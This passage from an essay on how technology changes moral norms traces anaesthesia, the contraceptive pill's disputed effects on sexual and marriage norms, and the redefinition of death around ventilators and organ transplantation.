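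The same hospital averaged 39 operations a year from 1836 to 1846 and 189 a year in the decade after ether arrived, according to HistoryNet. Anaesthesia cannot explain the whole rise, but it let surgeons work more slowly and made patients less afraid to come. Soldiers had to wait longer for anaesthesia. *Use of chloroform by British army surgeons during the Crimean War* cites a historian who could find only one definite report of British army surgeons using it for battlefield wounds before 1854.

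Beliefs about who could feel pain lasted well into the twentieth century. Bourke (2014), in *Pain Sensitivity*, shows that they were often contradictory. Doctors described immigrants and the poor both as too coarse to feel much and as prone to making a fuss about nothing. Either description gave doctors a reason to ignore a complaint. In 1914 the chief surgeon of St Agnes Hospital, writing in a journal for African-American doctors, urged colleagues to treat Black patients like any others in surgery, but even he conceded that their "sensibilities" were less acute. According to Bourke, such judgments began to seem scandalous in the 1980s.

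Well over a century after painless surgery became the norm, that norm still did not fully cover newborn babies. Many doctors doubted that a premature baby could feel pain as an adult does, and they feared that strong anaesthetics would kill it. They sometimes operated with little more than a drug to keep the baby still.

Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987), in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, tested whether this was safe. They studied sixteen premature babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a form of curare, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The researchers measured stress hormones such as adrenaline, as well as blood sugar and related substances. The babies without fentanyl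 had much larger stress responses and more problems with circulation and metabolism after the operation.

In 2019 the journal *Anesthesiology* published a retrospective on this trial titled *Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants*. The trial included only sixteen babies, and it measured hormones, though a body can produce a stress response without the baby feeling anything. But doctors had withheld strong drugs partly for the babies' safety, and the babies who got the drug did better. Pain relief for newborns has since become standard.

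### What people could have settled in 1845

Anyone with a Bible and some knowledge of farming could have made Simpson's argument about thorns and thistles in 1845. Doctors could also have noticed then that they already used opium to dull both pain and consciousness, so they could hardly object in principle to doing either.

In 1842 a surgeon in Nottinghamshire amputated the leg of a labourer, James Wombell, while he was in a mesmeric trance. Wombell lay still throughout. Critics argued that he must have been pretending, because an insensible leg would have jerked when the surgeon cut the nerve. The case was an occasion to debate whether surgeons ought to operate on people in a trance, but Stephanie Snow's account of the dispute is almost entirely about whether the trance was real.

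James Braid, a Manchester surgeon who developed hypnosis, came closer to the moral problem. He found that patients who knew an operation was about to happen could not relax into a deep enough trance, so he advised doctors to get patients' consent in advance without telling them when they would operate. This raises the question of how far earlier consent covers what a doctor does to someone who can no longer object. Doctors could have discussed that question thoroughly before ether came into use.

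Doctors could answer other questions only through experience, such as how often chloroform would kill and whether wounds would heal as well without pain. Simpson's distinction between contractions and pain became much more persuasive once doctors had watched women give birth under chloroform. John Elliotson, a London physician who defended mesmerism, recognised the need for experience in June 1846, four months before the Boston demonstration. He said that doctors would spare patients the pain of surgery if they could produce insensibility at will, but that they could learn only from experience whether this was possible.

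The treatment of newborns is harder to classify. Doctors needed a trial to learn whether fentanyl was safe for premature babies. But long before the trial, they could have agreed to assume that a patient could feel pain until someone showed otherwise, and they could then have looked for a safe drug with more urgency. The same rule would have helped the patients whom surgeons thought could not suffer because they were poor or dark-skinned.

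Simpson made one prediction about values, telling Meigs that women would eventually laugh at the case for natural pain and choose anaesthesia. Many did within his lifetime. But in 1969, the anaesthetist Donald Caton arrived at the University of Florida to start a programme in pain relief for childbirth and was surprised to find many women vehemently against it, as he recalls in *The Influence of Social Values on Obstetric Anesthesia* (Caton, 2015).

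## Contraception: when the cost of breaking a norm fell

Contraception mostly made an old option, sex outside marriage, less dangerous, whereas anaesthesia gave surgeons a new one. The history of contraception is therefore a good test of how far a moral norm depends on the consequences of breaking it.

In the United States, the norm against sex before marriage weakened greatly. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports that about 6% of women in 1900 had had premarital sex by age 19, compared with 75% in 2002. Women in 1900 had good reason to hide it, so the first figure may be too low, but secrecy could hardly explain such a large gap.

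Approval of premarital sex rose later than the behaviour itself. In 1968 about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women told pollsters that it was not wrong or only sometimes wrong. By 1983 the figures were 73% and 45%. In Gallup's polls of the early 2020s, over seven in ten American adults called sex between an unmarried man and woman morally acceptable, and about nine in ten said the same of birth control.

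The contraceptive pill cannot have started this change. American regulators approved it in 1960, and married women took it up quickly, but Goldin and Katz (2002) find in *The Power of the Pill* that young single women were only just beginning to use it around 1967. Most of the 19-year-olds who had had sex by 1968 must have used older methods or no contraception.

### Why parents teach shame

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues explain the change with an economic model. In the model, parents teach their daughters to be ashamed of a pregnancy outside marriage because shame protects them, and parents put less effort into this as the danger shrinks.

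A young woman in the model compares the enjoyment she expects from sex with its expected cost. If she becomes pregnant, she will earn less than she could have and will probably marry a man who earns less too. She will also feel shame, although less of it if many other girls are having sex. She pays these costs only if she becomes pregnant, so she has sex if her enjoyment is greater than this threshold:

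threshold = chance of pregnancy × (lost prospects + shame − relief from peers)

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put the chance of pregnancy over a sexually active girl's teenage years at 45% in 1900 and 20% in about 2000. Suppose, in made-up units, that lost prospects count for 10 and shame for 5, and that relief from peers takes off 1, leaving 14. Multiplying 14 by the chance of pregnancy gives the threshold that enjoyment must exceed, which is 6.3 in 1900 and 2.8 in 2000. A woman whose enjoyment is worth 4 would abstain in 1900 and have sex in 2000, even though a pregnancy would shame her just as much. If shame then drops to 3 and relief from peers rises to 2, the threshold falls to 2.2.

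Parents decide how much shame to instil in a daughter. They care about her future standard of living but not her enjoyment of sex, and teaching her takes time they could spend on something else. A lower chance of pregnancy reduces the return on their effort in two ways. The daughter gives less weight to the shame of pregnancy, so the lesson deters her less, and if it does deter her, it is less likely to have prevented a pregnancy. All else being equal, the return therefore depends on the square of the chance of pregnancy. That chance fell from about 0.20 to 0.04 over the century.

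However, as sex becomes safer, more girls may be close to the threshold where a little extra shame can change their decision, which gives parents a reason to teach more. In the simulation, this roughly cancels out the reason to teach less until the 1980s, and then parents' efforts drop steeply. If the model is right, contraception can improve for decades with little visible effect on what parents teach, so a norm's stability is not good evidence that it will last.

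Churches and governments also had reasons to encourage shame, since they often had to support unmarried mothers and their children. An English statute of 1610 sent a woman to a house of correction for a year if her illegitimate child might become a cost to the parish. In eighteenth-century Ireland, churchwardens hired women called "lifters" to carry abandoned babies secretly into the next parish. One lifter moved 27 babies in a year, seven of whom died in her care. In New Haven, Connecticut, premarital sex made up 69% of criminal court cases between 1710 and 1750. In an extended version of the model, an institution spends resources to make parents ashamed of a daughter's pregnancy, and it too makes less effort as contraception improves.

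### How far the model can be trusted

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit the United States around 2000. For example, women with college degrees were less likely to have had premarital sex as teenagers, and the model reproduces this by giving them more to lose. The researchers then started the model in 1900 and changed only the quality of contraception. The share of girls having premarital sex in the model rose from 26% to 64%. The model correctly predicts an increase, but its starting share is far above the historical 6%. Adding churches and the state lowers the model's starting share to 17%.

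They also used the model to separate the effect of safer sex from the effect of weaker shame. If parents had gone on teaching as much shame as in 1900, 53% of girls would have had premarital sex by the end of the century, instead of 64%. If parents in 1900 had taught as little shame as modern parents do, the figure then would have been 43% instead of 26%. Weaker shame therefore accounts for 11 to 17 points of the 38-point rise, depending on which change comes first in the calculation, and safer sex accounts for most of the rise.

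There is some direct evidence that shame affects behaviour. Researchers interviewed American teenagers in the mid-1990s and again a year or two later. Among girls who had not had sex by the first interview, those who expected to feel less shame were more likely to have started by the second. Girls whose expected shame was one standard deviation lower were about five percentage points more likely to have done so. But the measure of shame combined eleven answers, including some about religion, so it may also have reflected other differences between strict and relaxed families.

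The model explains behaviour better than it explains approval. It measures a generation's approval by how many of its members had premarital sex, so approval lags behind behaviour only because older generations are still alive. That can explain a slow rise, but approval among American women tripled between 1968 and 1983, which seems too fast to come from younger generations replacing older ones. Many women had probably changed their minds, and the model does not explain why.

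It is also questionable whether the model's input is a technology. The series for contraceptive failure averages over every method teenagers used, including no method. It improved partly because the share of teenagers using some form of contraception doubled, from 40% to 80%, as doctors, schools and birth control clinics spread information. The pill had very little effect on the series, because few teenagers used it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues treat the improvement as an outside influence on families. But a girl who is too ashamed to ask for contraception will go without it, so the decline in shame may have helped to cause the improvement that is supposed to explain it.

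Some institutions gave reasons that the model leaves out. In 1968 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not stop children from suing over a parent's death merely because they were illegitimate. The Court appealed to equal protection, and over the following years it removed nearly all the legal disadvantages of illegitimacy. Safer sex may have made judges more willing to do this, but they could have applied the principle that children should not suffer for their parents' conduct at any time.

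Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also ask why people gave up the rules about premarital sex quickly, while many religious rules about food have survived. They suggest that sexual desire is unusually strong and that contraception made the rule easy to break in private. But a person can also eat pork in private, so their explanation depends mostly on the strength of desire.

### Evidence from American state laws

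The pill arrived in the same years as the revived women's movement, new laws against discrimination and wider access to abortion, so it is hard to separate its effects from theirs. Even basic facts about its use are scarce. A major American fertility survey in 1970 left out unmarried women because its directors were uneasy about asking "never-married young girls" about contraception.

Goldin and Katz partly solved this problem by using differences in state law. In the late 1960s an unmarried woman under the age of majority, which was 21 in most states, usually needed a parent's consent to get the pill. An 18-year-old could legally get it on her own in only nine states in 1969, but in thirty in 1971. States had changed their laws mainly because men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam, not because teenagers wanted contraception. Economists could therefore compare similar women who gained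 access at different ages because of where and when they were born.

The laws affected whether young women took the pill. In 1971, never-married women aged 15 to 19 were about a third more likely to have taken it if they lived in one of the twelve most permissive states. In other states, some women still got a prescription by pretending to be engaged or to have irregular periods.

Goldin and Katz conclude that the pill led women with college degrees to marry later and to enter professions such as law. A woman could now spend years in training without abstaining from sex or risking pregnancy. She also had less reason to fear that the desirable men would all be married by the time she finished, because other people were postponing marriage too. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980.

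Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, extended the method to women at all levels of education. Women who could get the pill before 21 were about 8% more likely to be in the labour force in their late twenties, and 14–18% less likely to have had a child before 22. Bailey (2009), in *Erratum and Addendum*, found that three coding errors had inflated the estimate for births. Correcting them reduced the estimated fall in early births from 7.1–9.3 percentage points to 0.9–1.5.

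Caitlin Myers made a broader challenge in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012), pointing out that earlier researchers disagreed about when young women gained access to the pill in 35 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Myers established the dates from statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports. Many states had let minors consent to the pill and to abortion at about the same time, so Myers also estimated the effects of the two separately.

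With these changes, the pill had little or no effect on how many women married or gave birth young, but abortion had a clear effect. In the 2012 draft, legalising abortion reduced the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 percentage points, or by 5.0 points where minors could consent for themselves. It also reduced marriages before that age, mostly "shotgun" marriages prompted by pregnancy. According to the World Bank's *Power of the Pill or Power of Abortion?*, a blog post on the draft, Myers's legal dates alone made the pill's effect small and statistically insignificant, even in Goldin and Katz's own data.

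Myers's explanation for why the pill did not reduce early births is that it made each sexual relationship less likely to lead to pregnancy, but more teenagers had sex, so the number of pregnancies barely changed. In the published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), Myers therefore concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, while abortion let large numbers of women delay marriage and motherhood. The evidence for the pill's role is weaker because it comes from trends in sexual behaviour across generations, which other changes could also have caused.

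Bailey's 2009 correction gives good reason to doubt that abortion explains the fall in first births. Early access to the pill reduced first births among women aged 18 to 21, the ages at which the laws should have mattered, and had almost no effect at 15 to 17 or after 22. The reduction was larger, 2 to 2.8 points, among women born before 1950, who had already turned 21 or were about to when the first states legalised abortion on request in 1970.

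Newer studies have not settled the dispute. Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, used Myers's dates with statistical methods designed for laws that take effect at different times, and found no robust effect of the pill on whether women finished college. She also found that trends in women's education already differed between states before abortion became legal there, which makes abortion laws a doubtful natural experiment for education. By contrast, Noghanibehambari, Slusky and colleagues (2026), in *The Multigenerational Effects of Legal Access to the Pill on Infant Health*, find signs that women with legal access as minors postponed having children.

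The pill probably delayed some births, though far fewer than economists first thought, and abortion seems to have had the larger effect on early marriage. These estimates measure marriage, births and careers, so they are only indirect evidence of what people considered right. Americans had long expected a man to marry a woman he had made pregnant, but Pakaluk (2014) finds that wider access to the pill among married women increased births outside marriage, mainly because fewer couples married after a birth. If so, the pill weakened this norm even for couples whose contraception had failed.

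### Three other countries

Japan did not approve the modern low-dose pill as a contraceptive until 1999. Abortion had been widely available there since the late 1940s, and couples who used contraception relied mainly on condoms. Premarital sex nevertheless became much more common among young Japanese people in the decades before 1999, and women married later, so neither change required the pill. Norms about sex can also change without a similar change in norms about childbearing. Births outside marriage remained rare in Japan while they became common in the United States.

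Sweden, by contrast, introduced the pill in the 1960s, while abortion was still illegal. Ragan (2025), in *Contraceptive access and teen childbearing*, argues from Swedish data that small differences in the cost of getting contraception can greatly affect birth rates among the teenagers most at risk. Contraception can evidently matter a good deal where abortion is not available as a substitute, which may partly explain why American studies covering different years disagree.

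Existing morals can block a technology's effects, as happened with the pill in parts of the Netherlands. The country made the pill available to minors in 1970. Marie and Zwiers (2025), in *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access*, find that young women from less conservative areas then tended to marry and have children later, and eventually got more education. These effects disappeared where more of the local doctors and pharmacists, who controlled the supply, opposed the pill on religious grounds, even though the law was the same everywhere.

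### The campaign that produced the pill

The pill was developed partly because people had already rejected the morality it is credited with overturning. In 1873 the US Congress passed the Comstock Law, which treated contraceptives as obscene. Margaret Sanger opened the country's first birth control clinic in 1916, in defiance of state law. Forty years before the pill, she argued in *Woman and the New Race* (1920) that a woman who did not control her own body could not be free.

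According to Goldin and Katz's chronology, Sanger persuaded Katharine Dexter McCormick in 1950 to pay for research on a contraceptive pill. McCormick, an heiress who had trained as a biologist and campaigned for women's right to vote, promised the researcher Gregory Pincus in 1953 that she would fund his work until it was finished. Pincus and the gynaecologist John Rock began the first tests the next year. When American regulators approved the pill in 1960, 22 states still had some general ban on selling contraceptives.

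The pill suited Sanger's purpose. As Bailey explains, a woman could take it without her partner's agreement or knowledge, and she could decide to do so when sex was not imminent. It was also more reliable than the alternatives. According to figures Goldin and Katz cite, about 3% of women on the pill become pregnant in a year of typical use, compared with 12% for condoms and 20% for the diaphragm.

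Sanger and McCormick helped bring about the pill because of values they already held, whereas nobody developed the pistol to discredit duelling. Those values contributed to both the pill and women's sexual autonomy, so the pill does not deserve sole credit for that autonomy.

In 1931 the novelist H. G. Wells predicted that within a hundred years the birth control movement Sanger had started would be "the most influential of all time". Predicting that birth control would matter a great deal was much easier than predicting which norms would change and how. Early sales gave little hint of what single women would do, because the pill was at first a medicine for married women. By 1965, 41% of married American women under 30 who used contraception were on the pill.

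### The Catholic Church deliberates

Churches had debated contraception well before the pill. In 1930 the Anglican bishops accepted it for married couples in some circumstances, and Pope Pius XI condemned it a few months later. Catholics could limit their families only by avoiding sex on fertile days.

The pill reopened the question because it put no barrier between husband and wife. It used synthetic hormones to stop ovulation, which natural hormones also do during pregnancy. Rock, a Catholic himself, argued in *The Time Has Come* (1963) that the pill merely extended the infertile period the Church already allowed couples to use. In an unusually pure case of conceptual mediation, Catholics had to decide whether the pill was a kind of contraception, which the old rule prohibited, or a way of regulating the natural cycle, which it allowed.

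Pope John XXIII set up a commission on birth control in 1963, and his successor, Paul VI, added more theologians and doctors, as well as married couples. Patrick and Patricia Crowley, an American couple on the commission, brought it letters from Catholics who said timed abstinence had strained their marriages. In 1966 a large majority concluded that married couples could responsibly use contraception. They no longer relied on Rock's distinction, since their reasoning applied to other methods too. A minority replied that the Church could not have been wrong about such a serious matter for so long.

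Paul VI sided with the commission's minority. His encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, issued in July 1968, forbade any act "specifically intended to prevent procreation", in the translation that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues quote. The commission had reflected carefully and heard from people with experience, but it could only advise, and the pope did not think a majority could settle the question.

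Paul VI also warned in the encyclical that contraception would make infidelity easier, lower moral standards and lead men to lose respect for women, and that governments might impose it on their citizens. Catholics still argue over how much of this came true. Premarital sex became more common, but in the United States it had been spreading for decades before the pill. People who regard women's control over their own fertility as a form of respect will not accept the spread of contraception alone as evidence that respect for women declined.

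By the time the pope decided, the pill had been on sale in the United States for eight years. Many Catholic couples had started using it while the commission met, some of them expecting the rule to change, and most kept using it when the rule stayed the same. By 1970 most married Catholic women in the United States who used birth control were using a method the Church forbade. Goldin and Katz find that among never-married teenage girls in 1971, Catholics were about one percentage point less likely than otherwise similar non-Catholics to have taken the pill, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

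## Ventilators, transplants and the redefinition of death

A surgeon may not kill one patient to get organs for another. Doctors accepted this rule before the first heart transplant, and nearly all accept it now. Yet since the 1960s surgeons have removed organs from patients whose hearts were still beating, which most people in 1950 would have called killing. They could do so without openly giving up the rule because doctors, and later lawmakers, came to count these patients as dead. Many people broke the norm against premarital sex and later stopped believing in it, but in transplantation the norm stayed in place while the concept of death changed.

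### Patients nobody could classify

A mechanical ventilator pumps air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe. Before hospitals had ventilators, a patient whose brain stopped working also stopped breathing, and the heart failed within minutes. But a heart can beat without the brain as long as it gets oxygen. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) dates the first mass-produced ventilator to 1955. Hospitals soon had patients with warm skin and a pulse but no reflexes and no electrical brain activity detectable on an electroencephalogram (EEG).

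Nickel and colleagues quote the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". Lane compares the ventilator with the refrigerator, which made daily ice deliveries unnecessary. Nobody who owned a refrigerator wondered whether keeping food fresh still required ice. Doctors, by contrast, had wanted ventilators to keep patients alive, but were now unsure what their duty to these patients required.

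Doctors who agreed on a patient's condition could disagree about whether to call it death. In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist at the Massachusetts General Hospital, saw a patient on a ventilator who had had a massive brain haemorrhage. Schwab found no reflexes, no breathing and no activity on the EEG, and considered the patient dead although the heart was still beating. Five years later the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described the same condition and named it *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma". All their patients' hearts stopped within days, but Mollaret and Goulon doubted that this gave them the right to say where life ended.

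In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He answered on 24 November, according to the Vatican's *Speeches 1957*. He said that doctors had to use ordinary means of keeping a patient alive, meaning those that imposed no grave burden, but could eventually stop using extraordinary ones in hopeless cases. He left the definition of death to doctors and claimed no Church authority over it, whereas about a decade later Paul VI insisted that the Church had authority over contraception. One American newspaper reported that the speech allowed doctors to do everything possible to keep hopelessly ill patients alive, while another reported that it allowed them to stop.

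The pope's advice on treatment did not depend on any definition of death. If a ventilator was an extraordinary means, a doctor could switch it off while the patient was still alive.

### Organs that could not wait

Transplant surgeons could take a kidney from a healthy volunteer, who would still have another, or from a corpse. But hearts and livers spoil quickly without blood, so surgeons wanted to remove them while the donor's circulation continued.

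Before the first human heart transplant, some surgeons were already taking kidneys from donors who were not dead by the usual test. *Crossing the Rubicon* (MacDonald, 2017) finds that British health officials had known about this since at least 1966, and that the chief medical officer, George Godber, hoped to keep it from the public. The Swedish physician Gunnar Biörck explained that surgeons left the ventilator on, rather than switching it off and waiting, because they wanted a living kidney with blood flowing through it.

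In 1964 the British transplant surgeon Michael Woodruff warned that a doctor who knew somebody was waiting for a kidney could hardly avoid being influenced when deciding whether a patient had died. He urged the Ciba Foundation to hold a meeting on the ethics of transplantation, which it did in London in 1966. There the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre described five signs he had used to declare patients dead before taking their organs: fixed and dilated pupils, no reflexes, no unaided breathing, falling blood pressure and a flat EEG. Some participants admired his boldness, while others thought the practice suspect. They did not agree on whether to redefine death, or on which signs a new definition should use. Some warned against redefining it only to make transplants easier.

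This was a serious moral debate held before the first human heart transplant. The participants anticipated critics' main objection to the redefinition but did not settle it. Alexandre had already performed the kidney transplants he described, so they met too late to debate those in advance.

The old definition of death could still prevent a transplant. In 1964 James Hardy in Mississippi was ready to transplant a human heart, but nobody on his team would turn off the donor's ventilator. In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard performed the operation in Cape Town with the heart of Denise Darvall, a young woman with a fatal head injury. The recipient lived for eighteen days. By June 1968 surgeons around the world had performed 23 heart transplants, and only one recipient had survived for six months.

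The Australian surgeon Harry Windsor argued that Darvall's life had ended when a neurosurgeon judged her injury untreatable, not when someone turned off the ventilator. Relying on such a judgment worried him, because doctors had seen patients wake from long comas. He still performed Australia's first heart transplant that October.

### The Harvard committee

In early 1968 Harvard Medical School set up a committee under Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist known for exposing unethical experiments on patients. Its thirteen members included Schwab, the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray, a lawyer and a historian. The Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) appeared that August and proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death. Doctors were to look for four things:

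- The patient does not respond to anything, even intense pain.
- The patient makes no movements during an hour's observation, and does not try to breathe when doctors turn off the ventilator for three minutes.
- The patient has no reflexes, and the pupils are wide and do not react to light.
- The EEG, where a machine is available, is flat.

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out very low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, either of which can make a living brain appear dead.

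The committee told doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, it explained, they would be turning off the ventilator on someone who was still legally alive. It also advised that the doctors who declared death should take no part in a later transplant.

American courts were clear about the old definition. In 1958 a lawyer in Arkansas had argued that a woman who lay in a coma for seventeen days after a car crash had died in the crash with her husband. The state's supreme court refused to hear medical evidence for this, on the grounds that someone who was breathing was not dead. The committee nevertheless thought no new law was necessary. Courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors for the criteria, so they could adopt new criteria if doctors agreed on them.

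This was shrewd legal advice, but it treated the choice of criteria as a medical finding. A doctor can find out that a brain will never work again, but whether the patient is therefore dead also depends on what "dead" means, which the committee hardly discussed. It wrote only that an organ which could never function again was "for all practical purposes dead", and then extended this claim from the organ to the person. Truog makes a similar point in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). He says the committee was confident it could tell when a patient would never wake up, but it is not obvious that such a patient is dead.

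### Why the committee called it death

The report gave two reasons for a new definition. The first was that patients with no hope of recovery burdened their families and occupied hospital beds that others needed. The second was that "obsolete criteria" for death could cause controversy when surgeons sought organs. Historians disagree about which reason mattered more.

Giacomini (1997) studied the committee's files for *A change of heart and a change of mind?* and concluded that transplantation, perhaps of kidneys more than hearts, strongly influenced the final criteria. In October 1967, two months before Barnard's operation, Beecher told the dean that he and Murray thought it was time to redefine death. "Every major hospital has patients stacked up waiting for suitable donors," he wrote. Murray later replaced "irreversible coma" with "death" in a draft.

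Gary Belkin, another historian, thinks Beecher was mainly concerned with patients on ventilators. De Georgia agrees and points out that Schwab had been working on the criteria since the 1950s, when transplantation had barely begun. In September 1967 Beecher wrote to the dean about the "hopelessly unconscious patient" without making organs the issue. Three days after the first heart transplant, he gave a lecture arguing that futile treatment violated a patient's right to be let alone. Even Murray told Beecher that doctors would need to decide when a patient had died, whether or not a transplant followed, although in the same letter he regretted that kidneys were going to waste.

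The 24-hour wait may be weaker evidence against the organ theory than it seems. Time magazine observed that the wait appeared to rule out promptly transplanting an accident victim's heart, but added that the committee had special cases such as barbiturate poisoning in mind.

The two purposes did not require the same definition. Doctors needed permission to turn off a ventilator when treatment was useless, and the pope had already found a moral basis for that, but surgeons could not remove a beating heart without killing the patient unless the patient was already dead. Schwab at one point urged Beecher to define irreversible coma rather than death, which might have been enough for bedside care. Fear of prosecution gave doctors some reason to redefine death even when no transplant was planned. Still, concern for hopeless patients explains the tests better than it explains the choice of the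 word "death", which the need for organs probably influenced.

### How the new definition preserved the old rule

Under the dead donor rule, taking vital organs must not cause the donor's death. Under the old definition of death, removing a beating heart broke this rule, because the donor died when the heart stopped. Under the Harvard definition, a donor in the same physical condition was already dead before surgery.

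*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* describes the dead donor rule as a new norm that people promoted along with the concept of brain death. But according to a Dutch analysis that Nickel and colleagues cite, the norm stayed the same and only the definition of death changed. Although the prohibition on killing for organs was old, people had little need to state it as a rule about donors until surgeons had a reason to want organs from someone whose heart was beating.

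How much people think morality changed here depends on whether they think brain death is death. If it is, doctors corrected a mistake about when people die, and surgeons continued to respect the dead. Otherwise, surgeons began killing patients for their organs, and the new definition kept people from noticing. The wording of the rule did not change, which is consistent with both descriptions.

American state legislatures and courts recognised brain death one by one, with differing criteria. In 1972 a Virginia jury rejected a family's claim that transplant surgeons had killed their relative. In 1976 British medical colleges decided that loss of the brainstem, which controls breathing and wakefulness, was sufficient. A patient with some remaining electrical activity higher in the brain could therefore be declared dead in Britain but not in the United States.

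A presidential commission tried to end the confusion in 1981 with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that most states adopted. Under the act, a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem". Doctors had been declaring brain death for more than a decade by the time the commission supplied the argument that the Harvard committee had left out. The commission reasoned that a living body organises and regulates itself as a whole, which it can do only with a working brain. Without one, it argued, the body is a collection of organs that soon fail.

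### Bodies that kept going

The commission's argument implied that a brain-dead body would soon fail even on a ventilator. But in a 1998 article the neurologist Alan Shewmon, who had once defended brain death, collected about 175 cases in which the heart had kept beating for at least a week after the diagnosis. One boy, who had contracted meningitis at four, had survived for more than fourteen years. With nursing care, such bodies can digest food, heal wounds and fight infections. Shewmon (1997) had already concluded that patients whose other organs were intact were "fatally injured and in a deep coma" but not yet dead.

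Critics replied that doctors had not documented all of these diagnoses thoroughly, and that such long survival was very rare. The first objection could matter a good deal, but the second fails because if even a few bodies can organise themselves for years without a working brain, a body does not need one to do so.

A later presidential council accepted that the argument was weak but kept the conclusion that total brain failure is death, and offered a new reason for it. The council proposed that an organism is alive while it actively engages with its surroundings, which human beings do through consciousness and the drive to breathe. De Georgia cites a 2012 survey in which American neurologists gave no consistent rationale for equating brain death with death.

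In December 2013 doctors in Oakland, California, declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead after complications from a tonsillectomy. A court-appointed neurologist confirmed the diagnosis, but McMath's family refused to accept it and moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death. There her body went through puberty. New Jersey recorded her death in 2018, more than four years after the doctors in Oakland had declared her dead. After watching videos of her, the neurologist Alan Shewmon came to believe that she had sometimes moved on request, which would mean that she no longer met the criteria for brain death. Other neurologists were unconvinced because nobody had repeated the full examination.

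Many people use the concept of brain death differently from doctors. In a 2004 survey of more than 1,300 people in Ohio by Siminoff, Burant and Youngner, nearly everyone had heard of brain death, but only about a third knew that a brain-dead person was legally dead. Given a description of a brain-dead patient, 86% called the patient dead, but 57% also called a patient in a coma dead. A third would donate organs from at least one patient they considered alive. People may be confused about the facts, or they may care less about whether a donor is dead than about whether the donor could ever wake up.

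### The case for dropping the rule

Truog and the ethicist Franklin Miller have argued since 2008 that medicine should give up the dead donor rule. They agree with Shewmon that brain-dead patients are alive, but they do not want to stop transplants. They point out that doctors already turn off ventilators when patients or families ask, and that the patient dies as a result. Most people accept this because the patient has consented and has nothing left to gain from treatment. Truog and Miller think the same conditions can justify removing vital organs from someone who is about to die anyway.

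Defenders of the rule against killing donors usually reply that a doctor who turns off a ventilator lets the patient die of an illness, whereas a surgeon who removes a heart kills. Truog and Miller reject this distinction. The objection about trust is harder for them to answer. A rule that allows killing donors under certain conditions is too complicated for a frightened family to understand, unlike a simple ban. In a 2015 American survey, about seven in ten respondents said they would let a patient in an irreversible coma donate organs even if this caused death. But the patient was hypothetical, and respondents may feel differently about a relative.

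Decades earlier, the philosopher Hans Jonas had drawn a very different conclusion from similar doubts. He argued that because nobody knew exactly where life ended, doctors should err on the side of treating a patient as possibly alive. Truog and Miller are also uncertain about the boundary, but they think consent can provide the moral justification that the boundary was supposed to provide.

### Disputes over the words of the law

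The 1981 act requires the loss of all brain functions, but doctors do not test for all of them. In some patients who meet the standard criteria for brain death, the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, still releases hormones. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for American states, began drafting a revision in 2021. Some participants wanted to make the law fit the tests, and others wanted stricter tests or a right to refuse the diagnosis. The commission paused the work in September 2023 because the participants could not agree. A month later, four American medical societies published a guideline that allows doctors to declare brain death even if the hypothalamus is still releasing hormones, a practice that still conflicts with the wording of the act.

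Another dispute concerns donors who are not brain dead. Doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop and declare death a few minutes later. In a technique called normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons then clamp the arteries to the brain and restart the flow of warm blood through the rest of the body, which keeps the organs in better condition. In 2021, the American College of Physicians called for a pause in the use of this technique. It argued that the loss of circulation was not irreversible if surgeons can restart it, and that clamping the arteries ensures that the brain dies.

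Supporters answer that the loss was permanent, because it would not have reversed itself and the patient had a right not to be resuscitated. In their view, the clamps keep a procedure for saving organs from undoing a death that has already happened. The two sides disagree about whether "irreversible" means that nobody could restore circulation or that nobody will. As in 1968, doctors could keep both the practice and the dead donor rule by choosing a convenient meaning. That convenience is a reason to ask whether they would accept the meaning if organ donation didn't depend on it, though it doesn't make the meaning wrong.

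Woodruff's worry about doctors under pressure has proved at least as important as these questions of meaning. In July 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on 351 cases in which an organisation serving Kentucky had permission to recover organs but did not complete the donation. Investigators found that 73 patients had shown neurological signs incompatible with donation, and that at least 28 might not have been dead when the process of recovering their organs began. The department then widened its scrutiny to other organisations, and in September it moved to close one in Miami. The findings show that a strict rule about donors protects patients only if the people arranging a donation follow it. They are not evidence against the concept of brain death, because many of these patients were never candidates for that diagnosis.

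### Japan debates first

Japan took much longer to accept brain death. In 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed the country's first heart transplant, and the recipient died within three months. Critics doubted that the donor had been brain dead or that the recipient had needed a new heart, and they accused Wada of murder. No court convicted him, but Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until after a new law was passed in 1997.

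Japanese hospitals already had ventilators and brain-dead patients, so the technology was not entirely unfamiliar, but the country argued for nearly thirty years about whether to allow heart transplants before they became an ordinary treatment. Lock (1997), in *Culture, Technology and the New Death*, describes at least twenty national opinion surveys between 1983 and 1996, along with government panels and constant press coverage. The share of people who accepted brain death rose from 29% to about 45%. A government committee tried to reach a consensus but delivered a divided report in 1992.

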